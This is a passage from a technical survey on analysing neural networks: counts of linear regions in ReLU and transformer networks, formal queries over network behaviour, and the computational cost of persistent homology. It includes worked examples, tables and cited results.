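$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(x>0\ \wedge\ y>0\ \wedge\ F(x,y)>0\big),$$

which is false. They also give a formula for robustness near an input a:

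$$\forall x\,\big(d(x,a)<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ |F(x)-F(a)|<\delta\big).$$

Here d is a distance, and the formula requires the output to change by less than δ whenever the input moves by less than ε. Another formula finds the smallest change to a rejected credit application that would get it approved. These queries cover every input that meets the stated conditions, so a correct answer gives a guarantee about all of those inputs, which no collection of examples could provide.

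For networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers, a computer can answer any fixed query of this kind in polynomial time if the formula is linear, but the running time can be far too long in practice. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) prove in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* that without a limit on depth, very simple queries are NP-complete even for networks with a single input.

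Queries about F also can't reveal how a network produces its output, because they have the same answers for any two networks that compute the same function. Grohe and colleagues therefore study a second language that refers to neurons and weights. It can express questions such as which hidden neurons could be removed with barely any change to the output at a given input.

Both languages need an exact formula for the behaviour. For "the model helps with a dangerous request", someone could train a second network to score how dangerous a request is, then search for inputs with a high score and no refusal. But an exact search would cover every point in the input space, including the vast majority that don't correspond to any text. The search could easily return a meaningless point that the second network happens to score as dangerous.

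## Whether trained networks have far fewer regions than the worst case

A query that covers every region would be much more practical if trained networks had far fewer regions than the worst case allows. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick argued in two papers from 2019 that they do. Exponential counts depend on carefully chosen weights, such as those of the folding networks. Hanin and Rolnick took a similar network, which uses only 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth graph with 2ⁿ teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and constants, the network had far fewer linear pieces.

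### Pieces along a line

In a network with one input x, a new linear piece can start only where some neuron switches on or off. Write the neuron's sum as z(x) + b, where b is its constant, or bias, and z(x) is the weighted sum of what it receives. Over a tiny step dx, z changes by |z′(x)|dx, and the neuron switches if −b lies in the small range that z passes through. If b is random with probability density ρ, the chance of this is about ρ(−z(x))|z′(x)|dx. The expected number of switches in an interval I is therefore

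$$\int_I \mathbb{E}\big[\,|z'(x)|\,\rho(-z(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

If a neuron's average slope is at most C_grad and the density of its bias never exceeds C_bias, its expected number of switches on I is at most C_grad × C_bias times the length of I. For example, a normally distributed bias with a standard deviation of 1 has a maximum density of about 0.4, so a neuron with an average slope of 1 switches on average at most about 0.4 times per unit of length. This bound holds in every layer, so the expected number of pieces grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons, N.

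Depth affects the number of regions only through the slopes. A neuron can switch many times only if its sum rises and falls over a wide range, which requires steep slopes, or if its bias happens to lie in a narrow range that the sum keeps crossing. Hanin and Rolnick show that, with the usual random initialisation, the slopes stay moderate as long as the layers are wide compared with the number of layers. They also prove a lower limit proportional to N, and their results hold for any fixed line through a high-dimensional input space.

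### Regions in more dimensions

Their other paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extends the argument from lines to whole regions. For a network with n inputs and at least n neurons, the expected number of activation regions in a large enough cube satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{regions in the cube}]}{\text{volume of the cube}}\le\frac{(TN)^n}{n!},$$

where T depends on C_grad and C_bias. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is 2ᴺ, the number of on-off settings, which is true of any network.

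The formula can be understood by counting corners, the points where n boundaries meet. When N is much larger than n, there are about Nⁿ/n! ways to choose n neurons. By the same reasoning as on a line, each choice produces a limited number of corners per unit of volume on average. Each corner touches 2ⁿ regions, and any region without a corner inside the cube must reach the cube's sides, where the same argument applies in fewer dimensions. The factor Tⁿ absorbs the extra constants.

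The theorem assumes that the weights and biases come from continuous distributions, and that each bias remains random even when all the other parameters are known. It also requires bounds on the density of the biases and on the size of every neuron's gradient. The weights may depend on each other, so the theorem can cover trained networks, whose final weights are random because their initial weights were. But Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that training could make these bounds, C_bias and C_grad, grow without limit. The theorem excludes convolutional networks because they reuse their weights. Hanin and Rolnick believed that a similar result holds for these networks but had not checked the details.

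They also give a heuristic argument, which is not part of the theorem, that T should be about 1 when regions are counted over the whole input space. At initialisation, the gradients of neurons in late layers have the same spread as those in the first layer, so each neuron should add about as many regions as it would in a single layer. A deep network would then have about as many regions as a single-layer network with the same number of neurons, which is roughly Nⁿ/n! when N is much larger than n.

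### Region counts during training

Hanin and Rolnick tested these predictions on fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of pieces started very close to N. It fell slightly at first, then rose, and stayed within a small constant factor of N for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports similar results over 100 epochs. On planes through the origin and two training images, the number of regions started at about N²/2 and also changed little.

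The task may have been too easy to require more regions. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. A network with 96 neurons in three layers then had only slightly more pieces along each line.

In another experiment, they trained networks of the same size to memorise random labels for points in a plane. These networks had only two inputs, so the counts covered the whole input space. The predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The number of regions rose during training, and it rose more when the network memorised more points, until the task became too hard and training failed. With 5,000 points, no learning rate they tried raised the count above a small multiple of its starting value.

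The MNIST results are weaker evidence about the full 784-dimensional space. A single layer of 1,000 neurons divides a typical line into only 1,001 pieces, yet it divides the full space into 10³⁰¹ regions. Finding about as many pieces as neurons on a line therefore shows that depth has not multiplied the number of pieces there, but it doesn't show that the network has few regions in the full space.

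### How much smaller the map becomes

For 10,000 neurons and T = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Inputs | Nⁿ/n! |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 3 × 10³³ |
| 784 | about 10¹²⁰⁵ |

With two inputs and the 10,000 neurons arranged in 100 layers of 100, the folding construction gives at least 10³⁴⁰ regions, whereas the formula predicts 50 million for a typical network. Drammis and colleagues listed more regions than that in their largest enumerations. With three inputs, the list for a typical network would be more than a thousand times longer than theirs.

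With 784 inputs, 10¹²⁰⁵ is also far below the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹⁰ possible on-off settings, but it is still too many regions to list. For smaller networks with this many inputs, the number of regions may be no smaller than the number of settings. With 1,000 neurons, the formula gives about 10⁴²¹, more than the 10³⁰¹ possible settings, and it drops below the number of settings only at about 2,400 neurons. One of the MNIST networks that Hanin and Rolnick examined had three layers of 64 neurons. Since it had more inputs than neurons, their theorem limits it only to 2¹⁹² regions.

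Trained networks of this kind can come fairly close to the maximum. In the largest ones that Drammis and colleagues mapped, roughly a tenth of the possible settings occurred.

The proven bound is also much weaker than the heuristic. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) extends the theorem with T = 32 × C_grad × C_bias. Hanin and Rolnick initialised their biases with a standard deviation of 0.001, which makes C_bias about 400. Even if C_grad is 1, T is almost 13,000. For 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs, the bound is then more than 10⁴⁴⁰⁰ regions per unit of volume, which exceeds the number of on-off settings. The bound is this large because small biases crowd the boundaries together near the origin. Multiplying all the biases by 1,000 would enlarge the whole map by the same factor without changing the total number of regions.

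### Later results on average counts

Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) made the predictions more precise for networks with one input. In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, they prove that the expected number of pieces on the whole line, divided by N, approaches 1 as the layers become infinitely wide. Hanin and Rolnick had proved their result only for bounded intervals. Kogan and colleagues leave higher dimensions to future work.

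In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) derive a formula for the number of pieces in randomly initialised networks, and it also works well at ordinary widths. For two layers of 64 neurons, it predicts 54.3 pieces between −1 and 1, and simulations gave an average of 53.9. They then studied networks of the same size that classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. Before and after training, they counted how often neurons switched along straight lines between patients who were not in the training data.

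| Line between | Average change in switches after training |
|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| Two random points | −4.3% |

Each of the first three changes had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and initialisation. Training therefore moved boundaries from within the classes to the space between them, and little changed along lines between random points. In a network with a third layer of 64 neurons, the changes were largest in that layer, at −48.5% for malignant pairs and +30.5% for mixed pairs. These results all come from one dataset.

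These changes are also tiny compared with the full map. If the first layer's 64 hyperplanes are in general position, they alone cut the 30-dimensional space into about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ activation regions. Özkan and Hirsch point out that with two or more inputs, even the total size of the boundaries does not determine the number of regions.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of boundaries near the data. They add a little random noise to the biases so that the result doesn't depend on each boundary's exact position, then average the boundary area per unit of volume over the data. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, this density fell late in training, while the network became more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause errors). Patel and Montúfar prove that the density tends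 to be lower when a network's layers keep fewer dimensions of the input. They leave a detailed analysis of how training changes the density as an open problem. A lower density near the data would make that part of the space easier to map, but it doesn't limit the number of regions elsewhere.

The general pattern holds for maxout networks as well as ReLU networks. A *maxout* neuron computes several weighted sums and returns the largest. Tseran and Montúfar prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the expected number of regions in a maxout network is at most polynomial in the number of neurons, while the maximum for deep networks of fixed width is exponential. They also prove that a single maxout design can have widely different numbers of regions, each with positive probability. For convolutional networks, the formula of Xiong and colleagues gives the maximum for a single layer, not the typical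 number in a deep trained network.

### Exact counts with four and five inputs

The most direct test is to count every region of trained networks with more than two inputs and compare the totals with the single-layer prediction. The networks that Gaines and Bi trained on artificial data allow this on a small scale. The predictions below come from Zaslavsky's formula for one layer with the same total number of neurons.

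| Hidden layers | Neurons | Predicted, 4 inputs | Counted, 4 inputs | Predicted, 5 inputs | Counted, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 32 | 41,449 | 42,243 | 242,825 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 48 | 213,053 | 223,000 | 1.93 million | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 64 | 679,121 | 624,000 | 8.30 million | 5.03 million |

The first row had to match the prediction, because those networks have only one layer. The other rows do test the prediction, and most of their counts are within about 10% of it. The largest difference is for four layers and five inputs, where the networks had about 40% fewer regions than predicted. With four layers and four inputs, the folding construction would give at least 42 billion regions, so these trained networks have tens of thousands of times fewer regions than the worst case.

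This is good evidence for Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic, but only for narrow networks with few inputs and artificial data. A harder test would use real data with about ten inputs. For ten inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, the single-layer formula predicts about 108 million regions, while multiplying the maximum for each layer gives an upper limit of 3.4 billion. Drammis and colleagues have already listed about as many regions as the formula predicts for this case. Counting the regions of the same networks before and after training, at different depths but with the same number of neurons, would show whether the heuristic still holds. The training method should vary too, since *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization and During Training* (2023) aims to produce networks with far more regions than ordinary training seems to give.

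## Whether transformers have linear regions to count

The theory of region counts covers networks whose neurons output the largest of a few affine functions, as ReLU and maxout neurons do. Current language models mostly use other activation functions. Golden lists SwiGLU for Llama 3, GELU for Gemma 3 and Swish for Qwen 3. All three are smooth, so their neurons have no point at which they switch on. The softmax in attention is also smooth.

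These functions are also *analytic*, so their values on any small patch determine them everywhere. If a transformer built from them were affine on even a tiny patch of its input space, it would be affine on all of it, and the whole space would be a single linear region. A useful transformer is not affine everywhere, so it has no linear regions.

Going back to ReLU neurons would not fix this. Many language models use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become about (0.85, 1.13). The results all lie on a sphere, which contains no straight segments, so the step can't be affine on any patch.

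### Regions with blurred edges

One response is to keep the regions and blur their boundaries. A ReLU neuron with the sum z outputs the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, replace this choice with a probability for each function, e^z/(1 + e^z) for z and the rest for 0. The average of the two functions, weighted by these probabilities, is z × sigmoid(z), the simplest form of Swish.

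They also add a setting β between 0 and 1, which changes the probability of z to sigmoid(βz/(1 − β)). Setting β = ½ gives the version above. As β approaches 1 the neuron becomes a ReLU, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the linear function z/2. The same method turns max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, into an average with softmax weights. GELU has a similar form to Swish, but its weight comes from the normal distribution.

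Unlike an activation pattern, the probabilities show how close an input is to a boundary. At z = 0.1 the neuron is on with probability 0.52, and at z = 5 with probability 0.99. But the regions can no longer be counted, because every input belongs partly to every region. In the seven-region example network, no input turns all three neurons off. Yet at the centre of the triangle, where each neuron's sum is ⅓, the soft version gives each neuron a 42% chance of being off. Multiplying the three chances gives the impossible all-off pattern a probability of about 7%.

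### Attention that selects a single token

The other response is to change attention so that it has sharp boundaries. In an attention layer, each token's vector produces a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax divides the scores by a temperature τ and turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. As τ approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the weight, so each query selects one key and the output is that key's value.

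Su and Liu study this limit with the keys fixed and one query varying. Suppose a head (one of the attention calculations that run side by side in a layer) has the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). The query (1, 0) scores 2, 0 and −2 against them, so it selects the first key. Two keys k₁ and k₂ tie on the flat boundary q·(k₁ − k₂) = 0, so the queries that select a given key form a convex cell with flat sides.

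The cells form a *power diagram*, which assigns each query q to the key k with the smallest value of ‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖². This expands to ‖q‖² − 2q·k. Since ‖q‖² is the same for every key, the key with the highest score has the smallest value. If all keys have the same length, the diagram assigns each query to the nearest key.

With N tokens there are at most N cells, and some keys may have none. Suppose we add a fourth key at (½, ½). A query at that point gives the fourth key a score of ½ but gives the first two keys 1 each. The fourth key lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so its score is always a weighted average of theirs, and no query selects it. Only keys at the corners of the smallest convex shape containing all the keys have cells.

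Su and Liu count regions by which key scores highest and ignore the order of the other scores, which doesn't affect the output. The three keys above therefore give three regions, even though their scores can be ordered in six ways.

### Several heads and layers

A second head divides the same space differently, and the two divisions overlap. If its keys are (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, 2), its cells are the first head's cells rotated by 180 degrees. Each head has three boundary rays from the origin. Together, the six rays cut the plane into six joint cells, although there are nine pairs of keys taking one from each head.

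Su and Liu make this count using a *Minkowski sum*, the shape formed by adding every point of one shape to every point of another. Here both shapes are triangles. Adding their corners in pairs gives nine points. Three are at the origin, and the other six are the corners of the Minkowski sum, which is a hexagon. Each corner of the hexagon corresponds to one joint cell.

H heads can have at most N^H joint cells, but the dimension d of a token's vector also limits the count. Making a query longer multiplies all its scores by the same factor, which doesn't change which score is highest, so the cells are cones that meet at the origin. Counting them is like counting patches on a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space. When H is at least d, the number of cells therefore grows no faster than N^(d−1).

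A figure in Su and Liu's paper overstates the number of cells for three heads. With six tokens in three dimensions, it gives 6, 36 and 216 cells for one, two and three heads. But an inequality in their proof limits the count for three heads to the total for the three possible pairs, which is at most 3 × 36 = 108, so adding the third head can at most triple the maximum.

Inside a joint cell, every head returns a fixed value, so attention only shifts the token's vector by a constant. The ReLU neurons that follow then cut the cell along flat boundaries. The next layer can divide each of these pieces again, so the limits multiply. For L layers with H smaller than d, Su and Liu prove that the number of linear regions is at most

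$$\left(B\,N^{H}\right)^{L},$$

where B is Zaslavsky's limit for one layer of the ReLU neurons and doesn't depend on N.

The paper also constructs a network with at least $N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}$ regions. The network keeps one coordinate of the token's vector as a reference, and each active head selects one of $N$ keys according to the ratio between its own coordinate and the reference. Together the heads pick out $N^{\min(H,\,d-1)}$ small boxes. The attention layer shifts all of them to the same place, and the ReLU layer stretches the resulting box back to full size, so the next layer can divide it in the same way. This is the folding trick for ReLU networks, except that attention selects and shifts the boxes. The two results together show that the maximum number of regions grows as $N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}$ when everything except $N$ is fixed.

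### A model with 32 heads and 32 layers

For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model with 32 heads, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives

$$1000^{32\times 32}=10^{3072}.$$

This is a lower limit on the maximum, and it leaves out most of what the ReLU neurons could add. If each layer has 16,384 of them, a common proportion, B is about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit is then about 10¹³¹⁰⁰⁰, and almost all of that comes from the ReLU neurons. The formula describes how the maximum depends on the length of the text, but it doesn't estimate the total.

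The construction also needs more precision than 64-bit numbers provide. Each layer stretches its boxes by a factor of 8N, or 8,000 here, so after 32 layers a region is about 10⁻¹²⁵ wide in each active coordinate. Almost none of the 10³⁰⁷² regions contain a point that 64-bit numbers can represent.

Su and Liu also assume that the model has ReLU neurons and no normalisation, and that every query selects a single key. Their result is a maximum over all possible weights. They give no typical count for random or trained transformers, so there is nothing yet to compare with Hanin and Rolnick's results for ReLU networks.

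The condition that only one query varies and the keys stay fixed nearly holds in most language models when only the last token of a text changes. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so changing the last token leaves all the earlier keys and values unchanged in every layer. The condition does not hold exactly, because the last token also attends to itself and its own key changes.

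The boundaries can curve when even one key changes with the input. Suppose a token's vector (a, b) serves as both its query and its key. Its score with itself is a² + b², and its score with a fixed key at (1, 0) is a. The two scores are equal on the circle a² + b² = a, and the fixed key scores higher inside it, so the fixed key's cell is a disc. Su and Liu note that when all the tokens vary, the boundaries are generally quadratic, and the power diagram no longer describes the whole input space.

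*Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) lets the query, key and value all vary with the input, and replaces softmax with ReLU to get pieces with definite boundaries. On each piece the output is a cubic polynomial, because it is a product of a query, a key and a value that are each affine in the input. Two such layers can produce polynomials of degree 9, and 32 layers can reach degree 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Knowing the polynomial on one of these pieces is much less useful than knowing the matrix and vector that describe a network on a linear region.

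Attention can also produce linear pieces by calculating a maximum. If three tokens hold the numbers 2, 5 and 3, and each number serves as both score and value, attention returns about 4.65 at temperature 1, 4.9999 at temperature 0.2, and exactly 5 at temperature zero. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, use this to build transformers that approximate maxout networks as closely as desired, with three transformer layers for each maxout layer. The input can be the whole text, so the keys don't have to be fixed. They conclude that the number of linear regions transformers can attain grows exponentially with depth. With softmax, however, the transformer itself is still smooth, and the linear regions belong to the function it approximates.

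### Back to ordinary temperatures

Su and Liu prove that part of the picture survives at any temperature above zero. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the key with the highest score always gets the largest weight, and the cells of the power diagram stay exactly where they were. They also bound the error from treating that key as the only one. Suppose it leads every other key by at least δ. Then the output differs from the winner's value by at most

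$$D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau},$$

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. The error shrinks exponentially as the query moves away from the boundaries of its cell. A similar bound applies to the Jacobian of the output with respect to the query, which is zero inside a cell at temperature zero.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the winning key's lead in score. The table is for 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, with scores already divided by the usual scaling factor. It also assumes that all the other keys have equal scores, which is the least favourable case for the winning key.

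| Lead of the winning key | Weight of the winning key | Bound on the error, as a multiple of D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 135 |
| 5 | 13% | 6.7 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.05 |
| 12 | 99.4% | 0.006 |

The output is an average of the values, so its error can never exceed D, which makes the first two bounds useless. With a lead of 2, the winning key is the same as at temperature zero, but 99.3% of the output comes from other tokens. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens adds about 2.3 to the lead required for the same bound.

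In the network that Su and Liu construct to prove their lower limit, the winning key's score exceeds the next highest by at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ when there are 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1, no token would get more than about 1.3 times the weight of any other. Making the selection sharp would require multiplying the query weights by roughly 20 million. The error bound also covers only one head with fixed keys and values. In a deep model, a small error in one layer changes the queries in the next and can move a query into a different cell. The proof doesn't cover how such errors build up over 32 layers.

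Attention heads in real transformers often spread their weight over many tokens, and the zero-temperature limit describes the output of those heads poorly. It may work well for heads that put nearly all their weight on one token. Su and Liu report no experiments, so they don't show how common such heads are in trained models. One could find out by recording the lead of the winning key for each head over a large sample of texts. If most leads were above 10, the cells would be a reasonable approximation of what attention does. Even then, the normalisation steps and smooth activation functions would keep the model from being exactly linear inside a cell.

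Golden's detached Jacobian works no matter how widely attention spreads, and it reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. But each Jacobian holds for only one text, so this method provides no regions to count either.

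## Whether persistent homology can summarise the input space at an affordable cost

The inputs that a network assigns to one class form a shape with Betti numbers, even if the network is a transformer, which may have no linear regions. In a 784-dimensional space, only the Betti numbers from β₀ (the number of separate parts) to β₇₈₃ can be non-zero, so 784 numbers are enough to list them, however many linear regions the network has.

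The list of Betti numbers stays short even when the numbers themselves are enormous. Beshkov (2026) proves in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with N inputs, 5N hidden neurons and 2N outputs can produce a shape with the same Betti numbers as a product of N circles. For N = 2, that product is the surface of a doughnut, with Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. For N = 784, there are only 785 Betti numbers, but they add up to 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

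Such a summary could help to choose a network. Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, argue that if no network of a given design can produce a class region with the same Betti numbers as the true class, every network of that design misclassifies some inputs. Suppose the true class is a ring and the network can only produce regions without holes. Its region must include part of the hole or leave out part of the ring. An engineer who knew the Betti numbers of the data could rule out such designs before training, although the argument doesn't establish how many inputs they would misclassify.

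### Finding a loop among four points

Persistent homology starts from a finite set of points and a scale t. The *Vietoris–Rips complex* at scale t contains every group of points in which no two are more than t apart. Each group forms a *simplex*: a single point, an edge between two points, a filled triangle, a solid tetrahedron, or the equivalent for more points. As t grows, more simplices appear, and holes form and are filled in.

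*Ripser* (Bauer, 2019) uses the corners of a 3 by 4 rectangle as an example. The corners are labelled A, B, C and D in order, with A and B a distance of 3 apart. The edges AB and CD appear at scale 3, and BC and AD appear at scale 4, completing a loop. At scale 5 the two diagonals appear, together with all the triangles, which fill the loop, so the loop lasts from scale 4 to scale 5.

A computer finds this with a *boundary matrix*. Each simplex has a column, with a 1 in the row of each of its faces (an edge's faces are its two ends, and a triangle's are its three sides). Rows and columns follow the order in which the simplices appear. The lowest 1 in a column is its *pivot*. The computer goes through the columns from left to right. If a column has the same pivot as an earlier one, the computer adds the earlier column to it, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and repeats this until the column has a new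 pivot or has no 1s left.

The column for AD starts with 1s at A and D. Its pivot is D, as in the column for CD, and adding that column leaves A and C. Adding the column for BC leaves A and B, and adding the one for AB empties the column. An empty column means that its simplex has created a hole, here the loop AB, BC, CD, AD. If a column keeps a pivot, its simplex ends whatever the pivot created.

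| Simplex | Scale | Faces in the column | After reduction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3 | A, B | A, B | B joins A |
| CD | 3 | C, D | C, D | D joins C |
| BC | 4 | B, C | B, C | The two parts join |
| AD | 4 | A, D | Empty | A loop appears |
| AC | 5 | A, C | Empty | Another loop appears |
| BD | 5 | B, D | Empty | Another loop appears |
| ABC | 5 | AB, BC, AC | AB, BC, AC | Fills the loop that AC created |
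| ACD | 5 | CD, AD, AC | AB, CD, BC, AD | Fills the loop that AD created |
| ABD | 5 | AB, AD, BD | AB, AD, BD | Fills the loop that BD created |
| BCD | 5 | CD, BC, BD | Empty | A cavity appears |
| ABCD | 5 | All four triangles | All four triangles | Fills the cavity |

Holes that open and close at the same scale result only from the order of the columns, so the computer discards them. This leaves the loop, which opens at scale 4 and closes at scale 5, and the four separate parts. Two of the parts end at scale 3, one ends at scale 4, and one never ends.

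### What 1,000 points cost

To find out when loops close, the computer needs the triangles that could fill them, and 1,000 points form 166,167,000 triangles. For cavities it needs about 41 billion tetrahedra, which would take 166 gigabytes to store at 4 bytes each.

In the worst case, reduction takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simplices. With n points, the number of simplices grows as n³ for loops and n⁴ for cavities, so the number of steps grows as n⁹ and n¹². These exponents are too high, because the matrix has fewer rows than columns. *Average complexity of matrix reduction for clique filtrations* (Giunti, Houry and Kerber, 2021) gives a bound of r²c for r rows and c columns. For loops, r grows as n² and c as n³, so the bound grows as n⁷. For cavities, it grows as n¹⁰. The paper also constructs a family of examples whose reduction takes on the order of n⁷ steps. For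 loops among 1,000 points, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 1,300 years at a billion steps per second.

Persistent homology can be slow to compute even for a simple shape. *Worst-Case Examples for the Computation of Persistent Homology* (2026) describes a flat strip of n triangles with n more triangles attached to it like fins. The shape has no holes, yet the standard reduction takes cubic time because the order of the simplices makes the matrix columns fill up with 1s, which slows each addition. Typical inputs seem to take less time. Giunti and colleagues prove upper bounds on the average number of non-zero entries after reduction for two kinds of random input, which fits their hypothesis that the slow examples are unusual.

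*Persistent (Co)Homology in Matrix Multiplication Time* (2024) replaces the column additions with multiplications of large blocks, which lowers the exponent of the running time from 3 to that of the best matrix multiplication algorithm, currently about 2.37. But the algorithms with that exponent are faster only for matrices much too large to store.

### Skipping most of the columns

Bauer's program, Ripser, found the loops among 2,000 points in 2.4 seconds on a desktop computer, using 97 megabytes of memory. Those points form 1.3 billion triangles. Ripser is fast because it never reduces most of the matrix columns.

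Columns that end up empty usually take the most work, and much of that work is unnecessary. In the example, the reduced column for ACD has its pivot at AD, so AD created a loop and its own column will end up empty. A computer that processes triangles before edges can skip AD, a trick called *clearing*. Clearing doesn't help with the simplices of the highest dimension, which are the most numerous, because there are no higher-dimensional pivots to identify the columns to skip.

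Ripser gets round this by computing *cohomology*, which in practice means turning the matrix on its side. The births and deaths stay the same, but the computer now works upwards from the edges and never needs columns for the highest-dimensional simplices. For loops and cavities among 192 points, Bauer gives these counts:

| Method | Columns to reduce |
|---|---|
| Standard reduction | 56,050,096 |
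| Clearing only | 54,888,816 |
| Cohomology only | 1,179,808 |
| Cohomology and clearing | 1,161,472 |

The last step removes only 18,336 columns, but reducing them takes so long that cohomology without clearing is no faster in practice than the standard method.

Many of the remaining columns need no additions either, because the computer can read their pivots straight from the original matrix. With 192 random points on a sphere, this was true of all but 3,032 of the 1,143,135 pairs of births and deaths that involved cavities. Only one of those pairs, representing the sphere's hollow interior, lasted for any range of scales. Ripser took 0.66 seconds for the whole calculation, while an older program, Dionysus, took ten minutes.

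The number of coordinates hardly affects any of this, because Ripser needs only the distances between points. For 1,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with 150,528 numbers, computing all the distances takes about 75 billion multiplications, which can be done in seconds. The matrix then has the same maximum size as for 1,000 points in a plane. A high-dimensional input space causes trouble in other ways, because it requires more points and allows holes of higher dimension.

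### Smaller complexes and what they lose

The easiest way to save time is to compute less. *HOLE* (2025), a tool for studying a network's activations, counts only separate parts, which takes time nearly proportional to the number of edges. Another option is to use fewer points. Keeping 100 of 1,000 points reduces the number of triangles a thousandfold, but holes narrower than the gaps between the remaining points disappear. A *witness complex* also builds simplices from only a few points, called landmarks, but uses all the other points to decide which landmarks to join.

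*Linear-Size Approximations to the Vietoris-Rips Filtration* (Sheehy, 2012) keeps all the points at small scales and gradually thins them out as the scale grows. The number of simplices is then proportional to the number of points, n, and the births and deaths are provably close to the exact ones. This works if a fixed number of balls of half the radius is enough to cover any ball of data. Seven are enough for a disc in the plane, but a ball in 784 dimensions needs at least 2⁷⁸⁴, so the method depends on the data having far fewer than 784 intrinsic dimensions.

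*Lower Bounds for Approximating the Vietoris-Rips Filtration* (McCabe, 2026) proves that some condition of this kind is necessary. For any accuracy factor c below √2, there are sets of points whose every approximation within that factor has exponential size. Accepting a larger error is not a good solution, because an approximation within a factor c can miss any hole whose death scale is at most c² times its birth scale. The rectangle's loop, which lasts from scale 4 to scale 5, could already disappear at c = 1.12.

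*The Flood Complex* (2025) extends persistent homology to millions of points, but in three-dimensional space. For high-dimensional spaces, *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* describes persistent homology as effective only in special cases, such as when the structure of interest has few dimensions.

### Holes with hundreds of dimensions

Researchers usually compute only the first two or three Betti numbers, which would miss some of the holes that matter most. Suppose a classifier mislabels a small pocket of images that is surrounded on all sides by correctly labelled ones. Removing the pocket from the class region creates a loop in two dimensions, like the hexagon in the worked example, and a cavity in three. In 784 dimensions, it changes only β₇₈₃. The smallest Vietoris–Rips complex with a hole of that dimension has 1,568 points and about 10²³⁶ simplices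 of dimension 783. The rectangle is the two-dimensional version, with four points and four edges.

Complexity theory suggests that no method avoids this growth in general. *Complexity-Theoretic Limitations on Quantum Algorithms for Topological Data Analysis* (Schmidhuber and Lloyd, 2022) shows that, given a list of points, a list of the pairs to join, and a number k, computing the k-th Betti number exactly is #P-hard. Deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard, so estimating it to within any constant factor is NP-hard too. These results require k to grow with the number of points. Counting only loops fixes k at 1 and takes polynomial time.

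Schmidhuber and Lloyd were responding to hopes that quantum computers would be exponentially faster at this task. *Clique Homology is QMA1-hard* (Crichigno and Kohler, 2022) gives another reason for doubt by showing that deciding whether a complex has a hole is at least as hard as any problem in QMA₁. The class QMA contains problems whose solutions a quantum computer can check quickly, and QMA₁ is a version of it in which the computer never rejects a correct solution. The proof starts from a complex with 2ⁿ holes, one for each basic state of n quantum bits, and fills in the holes that violate a given set of constraints. A hole remains exactly when some quantum state satisfies all the constraints.

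Worst-case results leave open whether ordinary inputs are hard. Strelchuk, Subramanian and Wesołowski (2026), in *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation*, study random graphs in which each pair of n points is joined with probability ½. In half of the graphs, they also join k randomly chosen points all to each other. The complex keeps only simplices with at most k − 1 points, so it lacks the simplex that would fill this hidden group, and the group forms a hollow shell with a hole of dimension k − 2. Graphs without a hidden group almost never have a hole of that dimension. A quick method that estimated the number of these holes, called a Betti number, to within less than ½ could therefore detect the hidden group, which most researchers believe is infeasible for k between about 2 log₂ n and √n. With 1,000 points, these holes have roughly 18 to 29 dimensions. Strelchuk and colleagues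 do not claim that these graphs resemble the data people usually analyse.

### Experiments on small networks

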